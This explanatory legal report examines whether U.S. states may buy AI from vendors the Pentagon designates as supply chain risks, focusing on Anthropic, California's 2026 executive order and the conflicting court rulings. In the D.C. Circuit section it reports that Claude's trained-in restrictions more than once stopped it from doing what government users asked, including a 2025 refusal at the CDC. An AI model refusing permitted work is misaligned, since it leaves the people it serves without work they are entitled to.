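# Can state and local governments set AI purchasing rules that contradict national security designations?

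## Background: how states buy technology and how federal law overrides state law

State and local governments in the United States buy their own software and mostly choose their own suppliers, as federal agencies do. Federal officials sometimes bar a supplier from federal purchases because they believe its products endanger government systems. A formal finding of that kind is called a supply chain risk designation. In March 2026 the Department of Defense designated Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, and on March 30 California's governor ordered state officials to review such designations for themselves. Whether a state may keep buying from a vendor that the federal government has excluded, or refuse one that it accepts, depends on constitutional law that predates AI and on the details of how states spend money.

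### How a state buys technology

In public procurement, a government body invites offers from suppliers, compares them, checks that the winner is fit to hold a public contract, and signs. State legislatures write the rules for state agencies, and purchasing officials apply them. When many offices want the same software, a state often negotiates one master agreement that its departments can order from, which lowers the price and saves each office from negotiating separately.

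California made an agreement of this sort for Claude in June 2026. The California Governor's Office explained in *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026) that state agencies pay half the usual price, Anthropic trains their staff for free, and cities and counties may buy on the same terms. Departments order through a central online portal, according to the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026). The Department of Technology already uses Claude to find and patch flaws in state software, and the Department of Motor Vehicles uses it to cut waiting times. Because 58 counties and more than 480 cities can join, one state office's view of a vendor can affect purchasing across the state.

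California did not need federal permission to issue its directive on AI purchasing, the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), because the order rests solely on the state's constitution and statutes. State law also determines which firms a state will refuse to buy from. In the order, Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials to propose ways to refuse contracts to firms that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties, a ground for refusal that does not depend on federal procurement policy.

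State and local governments can buy some technology through the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency. Its Cooperative Purchasing Program lets state, local, tribal and educational bodies order information technology from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated prices (GSA 2024). The Congressional Research Service's *GSA's Federal Supply Schedule* lists three more such programs, including one for disasters and one for public health emergencies. On February 27, 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, GSA removed the company from the schedule. A city planning to order Claude that way would have needed another route, such as a contract with Anthropic or an order under a state agreement. GSA restored Anthropic after a federal court in California paused the president's directive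 on March 26 (GSA 2026). A federal decision about a vendor can therefore make a state's purchase slower or more expensive without making it unlawful.

### The Supremacy Clause

A state purchase or purchasing rule raises a constitutional problem when it conflicts with federal law. The Supremacy Clause in Article VI makes the Constitution, federal laws made "in Pursuance thereof" and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", and it requires state judges to follow them even when their own state's law conflicts. The displacement of state law under this clause is called preemption.

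*The Supremacy Clause*, by the law professors Nelson and Roosevelt, recounts that the Philadelphia Convention of 1787 began with a proposal to let the national legislature veto state laws. The delegates rejected it over James Madison's objections and approved an early version of the present clause. As a result, federal officials cannot cancel a California procurement rule just because they think it unwise. Someone has to point to a federal law, and a judge has to find that the state rule conflicts with it.

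Nelson, writing separately in the same work, adds that the clause does not oblige states to share the policy judgments behind federal statutes. A state may prefer a sales tax even though Congress raises money mainly through income taxes, and it may decline to criminalize possession of certain drugs that federal law bans, so long as federal agents can still enforce the ban. A state that thinks well of a vendor the Pentagon distrusts seems at first to be in a similar position, because it has reached a different judgment about its own affairs and the Pentagon remains free to act on its own judgment.

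State law yields only when it conflicts with the Constitution or with a valid federal statute or treaty. The U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed this in *Hencely v. Fluor*, a case about a contractor that supported the American military in Afghanistan. *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* (Miller & Chevalier, 2026) reports that the justices voted 6–3 on April 22, 2026, to let an injury suit under state law go forward. The federal government had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct at issue, and the wartime setting did not by itself override state law. Although an injury suit is very different from a software contract, the ruling makes it harder to argue that a state must give way merely because a subject touches national security. A challenger has to identify a valid federal law that overrides the state's.

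### The kinds of preemption

*Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer written for Congress, begins by distinguishing preemption that a federal statute states outright from preemption that judges infer from the statute's structure and purpose.

- Express preemption: Congress writes into a statute that states may not make or enforce certain rules.
- Impossibility preemption: nobody can obey the state law and the federal law at the same time.
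- Obstacle preemption: people can obey both, but the state law hinders the purposes of a federal statute.
- Field preemption: federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that no room remains for state rules, even ones in harmony with federal policy. The Supreme Court has treated nuclear safety and the registration of aliens this way.
- Foreign affairs preemption: a state law intrudes on federal control of foreign relations. Courts can find this even where Congress has passed nothing on the subject.

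Suppose Congress barred federal agencies from buying a company's software, and a state kept buying it. Express preemption would apply only if the statute also barred states from buying it. Impossibility preemption would be hard to show, since the state can buy the software while federal agencies refuse it, without either breaking the law. Field preemption would require a court to find that Congress had taken over the whole subject of who may buy such software, including state offices. Foreign affairs preemption would have some force if the company is Chinese or Russian, but little if it is American. Most of the argument would be about obstacle preemption, because it depends on how broadly a judge reads the statute's purpose.

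That breadth worries many lawyers. The usual test comes from *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), in which the Supreme Court asked whether a state law stood in the way of the "full purposes and objectives" of Congress. Nelson argues that the Supremacy Clause doesn't require such a broad test. In his view, judges should set state law aside only when following it would mean disregarding a directive in federal law, and legislators who pass a statute with one goal do not necessarily want to displace every state law that serves a different goal. Justice Clarence Thomas rejects the *Hines* test altogether. Other justices have kept it while quoting with approval Justice Anthony Kennedy's 1992 remark that a challenger must meet "a high threshold".

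The presumption against preemption can also help states. Under it, courts do not read a federal statute as displacing a state's traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless Congress clearly meant it to. Adkins and colleagues found that the Supreme Court has applied the presumption unevenly, calling it a cornerstone in some cases and ignoring it in others. Deeks and Eichensehr, two professors of national security law, note in *Federalism and the New National Security* that it has little or no force where foreign relations are involved. A state can therefore rely on it more safely when defending its purchase of an American product than when it has singled out a foreign country.

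### Exclusions and prohibitions

Federal action against a vendor can be an exclusion, which stops certain buyers from buying its product, or a prohibition, which bars everyone from selling the product or from using it. News reports often call both a "ban".

The Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky has faced two kinds of federal restriction. In 2017 the federal government barred certain Kaspersky products from its own systems. In 2024 the Commerce Department barred the company from providing antivirus software anywhere in the United States. Between the two bans, federal law let state offices use Kaspersky, and states made different choices. California and Nevada told their agencies to stop using it in 2017, while New Jersey waited until January 2023. The 2024 ban ended that choice because states cannot keep buying software that the company may not lawfully sell.

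Congress treated TikTok similarly. In 2022 it banned the app from federal devices, and in 2024 it passed a law to ban it nationwide unless its Chinese parent company sold it. States have also tried both kinds of ban. By March 2024, 39 states had restricted TikTok on government devices, according to a count that Deeks and Eichensehr cite. A federal judge dismissed a free-speech challenge by a group of academics to the Texas restrictions. Montana tried to ban the app statewide in 2023, but a federal judge blocked the law before the end of the year.

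The supply chain risk designation against Anthropic effectively kept the company from competing for certain military contracts and subcontracts, Newsday reported. It did not make Claude illegal, so California could still sign a statewide agreement for it three months later.

### Looser and stricter state rules

Where federal law leaves a state free to choose, the state can let its agencies buy from a vendor that the federal government excludes, or bar them from buying from one that the federal government allows.

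Section 2 of California's order is an example of a looser rule. When the federal government newly designates a company as a supply chain risk, the state's chief information security officer reviews the decision. If the officer concludes that the designation is improper, two state departments must issue guidance so that agencies "can continue to easily procure from that company". The order does not change the federal exclusion or require any agency to buy from the company.

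State purchasing rules that are stricter than federal ones are far more common than looser ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful AI model in January 2025, and by that May officials in a dozen states had restricted its use on government devices, while a federal bill to do the same for federal devices was still a proposal. Selective purchasing laws are an older kind of stricter rule, under which a state refuses contracts to companies because of where or with whom they do business. Massachusetts passed one against firms trading with Burma, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2000 in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council*. New Jersey passed another after Russia invaded Ukraine, and used it to drop the supplier Kyocera Document Solutions America. The American company did no business in Russia, but its Japanese parent also owned a Russian company. A federal judge ruled for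 the American company in 2023.

Most of the case law concerns stricter rules, probably because companies that lose state contracts have a measurable loss to sue over. When a looser rule lets a company keep its contract, that company has no reason to complain, and its competitors lose only an advantage. The federal government has the main objection to a looser rule, and it would have to sue the state itself or press it by other means.

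The leading precedents apply to the present AI dispute only by imperfect analogy, because it concerns a state rule that is looser than the federal one. New Jersey was penalizing companies that Congress and the president had chosen to leave alone, and the judge found that this disrupted carefully targeted federal sanctions. A state that keeps buying from an excluded vendor penalizes nobody, so any harm to federal policy would have to come some other way, such as through a weakness in state systems that connect to federal ones.

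### Four questions that decide a case

A federal exclusion that applies to federal agencies and their contractors does not, on its face, cover a state motor vehicle office. It may well cover a state university that does research for the Pentagon, because the university is a federal contractor.

Even when no federal rule binds a state, a court can strike down its purchasing rule for obstructing the purpose of a federal statute, as happened to Massachusetts. This is called obstacle preemption. To defeat a state rule that is looser than the federal one, a challenger would need to persuade a court that Congress meant to protect more than federal systems when it authorized the exclusion.

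States decide how to spend their own revenue, but Congress can attach conditions to the money it grants them. A single purchase may use both. California's Department of Health Care Services uses Claude in the internal work of running Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and the federal government pays a large part of Medicaid's administrative costs.

Courts give a state more latitude when it is a market participant, meaning an ordinary buyer or seller, than when it uses its contracts to govern how companies behave elsewhere. Grimmett (2012), in *State and Local Economic Sanctions*, explains that this doctrine answers the charge that a state has burdened commerce, but that critics think it doesn't protect the state against other constitutional claims. It may not even apply to foreign commerce. Parts of Newsom's order could be seen as regulation. In its preamble he calls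 procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior", and the order asks officials to design certifications in which vendors would explain their safeguards against misuse. Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) argues that those requirements could work as regulation in practice for any company that wants the state's business. The part of the order about federal designations is easier to defend as buying, because it only keeps a supplier available to the state's own offices.

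## The Anthropic designation and California's order

### The contract dispute

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. Judge Rita Lin later set out this history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and strikes its target without a human decision. Pentagon officials accepted those terms. They gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

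That fall the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei thought Claude was too unreliable to run weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not considered when they wrote the existing rules. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

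Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a company having any say over lawful military operations. On January 9, 2026, he told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause or be designated a supply chain risk. He also warned that he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Lin later found it hard to believe that officials who had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security also feared it might commit sabotage.

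### February 27 and the two designations

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote that he was directing his department to designate the company and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their contracts, such as writing advertisements.

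Civilian agencies responded immediately. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize the model. An Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic with concerns about the designation.

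The paperwork came after the announcement. On March 2 Michael finished a four-page memo arguing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also counted the company's statements to the press against it. On March 3 Hegseth signed determinations under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the military's national security systems, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here."

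Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hear challenges under section 4713. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped the government from carrying out the president's directive, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. It left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means. On April 8, however, the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the section 4713 designation, though it agreed to hear the case quickly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints part of the order, by Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. The judges compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of courts managing how the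 military obtains AI in wartime.

### Judge Lin's judgment

On August 27 Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, ruling without a trial because the facts that mattered were not in dispute. The company won on its free speech and due process claims and on its claims that Hegseth had broken the statute.

Officials violate the First Amendment when protected speech is a substantial reason for punishing someone, unless they can prove that they would have done the same without it. Government lawyers argued that a silent refusal by Anthropic would have led to the same designation. Lin did not accept this. Anthropic had imposed the same restrictions for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had called it a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. Michael had written that the risk grew when the company behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The lawyers also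 weakened their case by telling Lin that the Pentagon feared a secretly altered model whatever the contract said, which implied that signing would not have prevented the designation.

Lin concluded that section 3252 covers covert sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" and does not apply to a supplier who argues openly about contract terms. She also considered whether Anthropic could sabotage anything. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a Claude model does not change once Anthropic delivers it to a Pentagon system, and that the company can't see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The same evidence showed that Pentagon staff and outside cloud providers test each new version before they use it. In March Michael had warned of a shutdown in mid-operation, but a week later he wrote only about the danger of a poisoned update. Government lawyers conceded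 that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other opaque AI model. Lin found that the government's remaining objection was its distrust of a company that had questioned and criticized it.

Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress and his own department required. He had to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they were inadequate, but his letters did not discuss any. Pentagon regulations required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the penalties were imposed, although Lin noted that it could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about remote access.

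Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation canceled and to a permanent injunction, which she refused to delay even for seven days. Anthropic lost its argument that the president had no power to order agencies to drop a supplier, and it lost its claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps. The Pentagon may still end its contracts with the company by lawful means. Lin objected to the breadth of the penalties and the motive for them.

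### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude was a risk to its systems. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Officials were also unsure that the model would work when they needed it, after a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation then under way.

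Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors in mind. The majority relied on the words' ordinary meanings, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. The majority read "manipulate" to mean control skillfully and "deny" to mean decline to allow. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the court looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

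The constitutional claims failed too. The majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest it. It also found that officials had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term they considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

The two courts mostly considered different ways Anthropic might interfere with Claude. Lin dealt with the claim that Anthropic could reach into a model after delivery, while the majority was concerned with refusals that the company builds in beforehand. A model that nobody can alter remotely may still decline a task, so Lin's finding about access does not answer the majority's point. Her findings do weaken the factual support for that point. The refusal that government lawyers kept citing in her court happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and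 Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix it. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The majority's ruling is therefore easiest to defend as deference to a military prediction, and the majority said that courts owe "more deference" on such questions.

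Henderson dissented. In her view, Congress wrote the law against "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", not suppliers that openly enforce their contracts. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable would necessarily count as a manipulator as well as a risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition. That reverses her position and conflicts with her comment to the lawyers at the May hearing that she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness", as reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

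On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports the request, arguing that the panel relied on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare, but the dissent gives the other judges a clear question of statutory meaning to consider.

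### How one designation fell while the other stands

People often speak of "the" Anthropic designation, but the government took four separate actions against the company, and the two courts divided them.

| Federal action | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| President's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's technology, February 27 | Northern District of California | Agencies that carried it out violated Anthropic's rights |
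| Hegseth's ban on business between military contractors and Anthropic, February 27 | Northern District of California | Unlawful; the government conceded that no statute authorized it |
| Designation under section 3252, March 3 | Northern District of California | Unlawful; Anthropic entitled to have it vacated |
| Designation under section 4713, March 3, reaffirmed June 3 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld 2–1; Anthropic asked for rehearing on October 13 |

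A company challenging an exclusion under section 4713 must petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and Congress barred every other court from reviewing it. Lin therefore had no power over that designation, however similar the facts. The D.C. Circuit was not hearing an appeal from Lin's judgment and did not overturn it. Because the statutes use different words, a judge could find without contradiction that Anthropic is not "an adversary" who might subvert a system but is a "person" who might manipulate one.

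The findings about motive are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth acted under both statutes on the same day, after the same quarrel. Lin found that he was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that he was responding to a refused contract term. Neither court has to follow the other. The government had already appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin and the D.C. Circuit does not change its position, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to hear the dispute.

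A federal court has found that the government's case for calling Anthropic a national security risk was a pretext, but a valid designation still excludes the company from the Pentagon's supply chain. Because of this split, a state official can quote one federal court to call the designation baseless or another to defend it.

### Which designations California reviews

Newsom signed his order on March 30, 2026, four days after Lin's injunction, and it took effect that day. Of the two designations, only the one under section 4713 was then in effect. Section 2 of the order requires the security officer to review "any new designations of companies as supply chain risks by the federal government". On the most natural reading, a new designation is one made after March 30. Hegseth had designated Anthropic nearly four weeks earlier, so on that reading section 2 does not require a review of the case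 that evidently prompted it.

Anthropic's supporters could argue that the Pentagon brought the company back within the order on June 3. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reports that the department reaffirmed the designation that day and that the company filed a second petition against the reaffirmation. If a decision is distinct enough to need its own petition, a state official could reasonably call it a new designation. But the Pentagon was confirming an existing exclusion, and the petition was a precaution, which the court joined to the pending case a few weeks later. The order's wording seems to slightly favor leaving the reaffirmation out, but including it better fits Newsom's apparent purpose of having someone in Sacramento check federal judgments before state agencies acted on them.

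The security officer could also examine the March designation without deciding whether it is new. Under the last sentence of section 2, the officer "may also review other federal procurement changes" to see whether they improperly restrict procurement, and then recommend a response. That review could cover the March designation or GSA's removal of Anthropic from its catalogue. But it could lead only to a recommendation, because only a finding about a new designation triggers the mandatory purchasing guidance.

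Section 2 also covers foreign companies and products other than AI. If a federal agency designated a Chinese maker of network equipment, the officer would have to review that designation. The mandatory review excludes some federal labels with similar effects because they have a different name. The Pentagon, for example, keeps a list of "Chinese military companies", and listed firms are ineligible for certain federal contracts. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon had wrongly denied one listed firm, Hesai, advance notice and a chance to respond. California's officer could review such a listing but does not have to.

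### What makes a designation improper

Newsom did not define "improper", and the outcome in Anthropic's case would depend on the definition. If the word means unlawful, the security officer could call the section 3252 designation improper based on Lin's judgment, but would have trouble saying the same of the section 4713 designation while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands. The officer would also be giving a legal opinion, which is unusual work for a cybersecurity official.

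A technical reading suits the office better. Under it, the officer would ask whether the company's product endangers the systems that run it, regardless of what a court has held about the federal government's authority. Much of the evidence in Lin's judgment is relevant to that question, including the Pentagon's testing before each deployment and the government's concession that Claude is no riskier than comparable models. Even the D.C. Circuit's reasons don't obviously count against a state purchase, because the Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse a military task, and a motor vehicle office doesn't perform military tasks.

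That comfort is limited because the evidence about Anthropic's lack of access concerns Claude Gov, while ordinary customers normally buy the commercial version. Lin found that the commercial version has safeguards that can detect activity the company considers harmful and in some cases intervene. A state health department studying dangerous pathogens could face the kind of refusals that the CDC did. A careful officer would want to know which version each agency had bought, how quickly Anthropic fixes a wrongful refusal, and whether the agency could do its work another way in the meantime. A state could ask these questions about any AI supplier's reliability, and they would not by themselves justify using the federal designation as a guide for state purchases.

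On the broadest reading, a designation is improper whenever California disagrees with the policy behind it. Nothing in the text excludes this reading, and the preamble's references to mass surveillance and civil rights give it some support. But it would be the hardest reading to defend, because it would let a governor use a security review to favor a company for its politics, which is close to the reverse of what Lin found federal officials had done. Publishing technical reasons would protect the review from that charge, but the order does not require the officer to give or publish any. It also sets no deadline for the review, though it allows 120 days for most of its other tasks.

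### The Claude agreement and the future of the order

California did not need the review to buy Claude. It announced its statewide agreement on June 29, less than four weeks after the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation and before either court had ruled on the merits. The order does not suspend purchases while the security officer decides, and a finding that a designation was proper would not require agencies to stop buying. The agreement fits better with section 4, in which Newsom told officials to give state employees access to vetted AI tools within 120 days. Section 2 matters mainly as a signal to purchasing officers who might otherwise drop a supplier out of caution, as many federal contractors began to do with Anthropic in March.

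Recommendations on the order's vendor certifications were due on July 28. Newsom wanted the certifications to cover misuses including the distribution of child sexual abuse material and violations of civil rights, including through unlawful surveillance. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to remove their own limits on lawful uses. A company can satisfy both governments by writing different terms for each, as Anthropic already did for its military customers. It would have a problem only if one government refused it a contract because of the terms it offered the other.

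Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the next governor can keep, rewrite or rescind the order without asking the legislature. Anthropic could not sue to preserve the review, because the order includes the usual clause that it creates no rights enforceable against the state. The purchasing agreement is more secure because it rests on the state's ordinary power to make contracts. A governor who rescinded section 2 would still have to decide separately whether to keep buying Claude.

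## Whom a federal exclusion binds

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under section 4713 was in force when California signed its statewide agreement for Claude. The agreement broke no federal rule, because the designation controls only what federal agencies and their contractors buy for federal work. Federal officials also have powers that can cut a vendor off from every American buyer, including states, but Congress limited those powers to foreign threats. Whether a state can buy from an excluded vendor depends on which power federal officials use and whether the state is also working for the federal government.

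### Section 3252

Section 3252 gives its power to the secretaries of defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, they may take three kinds of "covered procurement action". They can reject a bidder that fails a qualification standard on supply chain risk, reject one that scores badly on that risk when officials compare bids, or stop a contractor from hiring a particular subcontractor.

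An action under section 3252 must concern a national security system, such as a computer system used for intelligence work, for commanding troops or inside a weapon. The definition in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023) leaves out systems for "routine administrative and business applications", such as payroll and logistics. An official therefore could not normally use the section to keep a vendor out of the Pentagon's own payroll office, let alone a state's. In her August judgment for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin added that the section does not let the secretary exclude a company from other federal agencies.

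Before acting, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must then notify congressional committees. In December 2024, Congress removed a requirement for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The Pentagon kept that requirement in its own regulations, so it still applied when Hegseth broke it in 2026.

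The official may also keep the reasons for an exclusion from the public. In that case the U.S. Code requires a warning to other federal agencies that may face the same risk, but it does not mention the states. California's security officer could end up reviewing a designation without knowing the reasons for it. That problem did not arise in Anthropic's case, because the government filed its whole record on the court's public docket.

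### Section 4713

The head of any federal executive agency can use section 4713 for that agency's purchases. The permitted actions resemble those in section 3252, but A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* (2026) explains that under section 4713 the Pentagon may also find that a contractor relying on the excluded company is not a "responsible source", which would keep the contractor from winning future awards.

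Section 4713 also covers far more technology: information technology of all kinds, including cloud computing; telecommunications; and anything with "embedded or incidental information technology". An agency head could use it to keep a vendor out of payroll software or a machine that merely contains some software. The definition also includes the processing of certain sensitive federal information on a "non-Federal information system", which can include a state's own computers if the state is handling that information under a federal contract.

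On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told department leaders to remove Anthropic's products from all military systems and networks within 180 days, and to write the restriction into current and future contracts with defense firms. The department also canceled its own contracts with Anthropic and stopped other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Clearinghouse's account of the D.C. Circuit case.

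All these measures concern federal purchases. Federal procurement law defines an "executive agency" as a federal department, a military department, an independent federal body or a wholly owned federal corporation. A state health department is none of these. It has received no order against buying Claude, so doing so with state money would only mean disagreeing with the Pentagon's judgment of the vendor.

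### Exclusion orders

Sections 3252 and 4713 let an agency protect its own purchases. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act created a way to exclude a vendor from many agencies at once. The U.S. Code's *Functions and authorities* lets an interagency council recommend an order excluding a company from federal purchases or removing its products from federal systems. The company gets notice and has 30 days to object. The secretary of homeland security can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the secretary of defense for the military and most national security systems, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

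If the three officials jointly exclude a vendor from the whole government, GSA helps carry out the exclusion by removing the vendor from its shared contracts. States that order through GSA's catalogue would then need another way to buy from that vendor, as they did when GSA dropped Anthropic in February.

Congress wrote that "Executive agencies shall comply" with these orders. In the same section, it told the council to develop criteria for sharing information about risks with "non-Federal entities". Congress therefore considered buyers outside the federal government and provided for them to receive warnings, but it required only federal agencies to comply. This is strong textual evidence that a state may draw its own conclusion from a federal warning.

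Officials have rarely used this process. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) found one publicly reported order, issued in September 2025 against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, and limited to intelligence contracts. They argued that President Trump's order to every agency to drop Anthropic had no apparent statutory basis, since it came without the council's recommendation, the notice or the three officials' orders. As of April 2026, the government had not issued an exclusion order against Anthropic, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary for contractors by the law firm Wiley.

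### How an exclusion reaches contractors

Exclusion orders reach private companies through a standard contract clause. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contractor may not provide an excluded product to the government or use it "as part of the performance of the contract". The contractor must search a federal database for new orders at least every three months. If it finds that it has used an excluded product, it has three business days to report this and ten more to describe its response. It must include the same terms in its subcontracts, and it can ask for a waiver.

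Because the clause refers to performance of the contract, it covers only use in carrying out that federal contract, as the National Law Review pointed out. "Use" has a wider meaning in section 889, the separate ban on certain Chinese telecom equipment. A company could run Claude in its marketing department and still comply with the clause, as long as it kept the model out of its government work.

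Lawyers disagree about whether this clause applies to Anthropic. A&O Shearman treats it as the main means of carrying out the section 4713 designation, and advises defense contractors to investigate and report their use of Claude. But the clause defines covered orders as those that remove or exclude a vendor under the council's procedure, and Wiley found no such order. Hegseth made his section 4713 decision as an agency head, about his own department's purchases, so it doesn't fit that definition easily. The text seems to favor the narrower reading. If that reading is right, a contractor has to follow the Pentagon's specific instructions and any new terms in its contract, but the standard clause does not by itself make the designation binding.

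### Commerce rules and Treasury sanctions

The Commerce Department's power over foreign technology comes from a 2019 executive order, which Trump based mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The commerce secretary may prohibit the "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of technology that poses an undue risk if its supplier is owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of a foreign adversary such as China or Russia. The order applies to any person subject to American jurisdiction, not only federal contractors. Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek fit this description of a supplier, but Anthropic does not.

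In 2024, for example, Commerce barred Kaspersky from selling its software and, after a short grace period, from sending updates to existing customers. People who kept using copies they already had did not face penalties. A state office could therefore leave Kaspersky installed without breaking the rule, but it could not lawfully get a new license from the company, and its old copy would soon have stopped recognizing new viruses.

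Treasury sanctions usually go further because they target a person or company instead of a product. Under a presidential emergency order, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control can add a name to its list of blocked persons. Americans must then freeze any of that person's property they hold and stop almost all dealings with them, including payments for software. The block also covers any company at least half owned by blocked persons. In June 2024 the Treasury sanctioned twelve Kaspersky executives but not the company itself, so sales ended because of the Commerce decision.

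A state might argue that a government is not a "person" under the sanctions rules, since courts often presume that the word excludes sovereigns. The argument would rarely help with a purchase, because the state needs a bank to send the payment and often a reseller to supply the license, and both are plainly persons. The vendor could not lawfully complete the sale either.

The emergency powers act is poorly suited to use against an American vendor. The president must declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and can block only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that Anthropic's investors include sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. An official might cite those investments as the foreign interest, but would still have to explain how a dispute between the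 Pentagon and a San Francisco company was a foreign threat. The Supreme Court has also shown that it will enforce the limits of the act's wording, holding in February 2026 that the power to regulate imports did not include a power to impose tariffs.

Even a foreign AI company might have a defense. The act does not let the president restrict the exchange of "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked an earlier attempt to ban TikTok. It is unclear whether the exemption protects a chatbot's answers or the files that make up a model.

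| Federal power | Who decides | What it can forbid | Who must obey | Effect on a state agency spending its own money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
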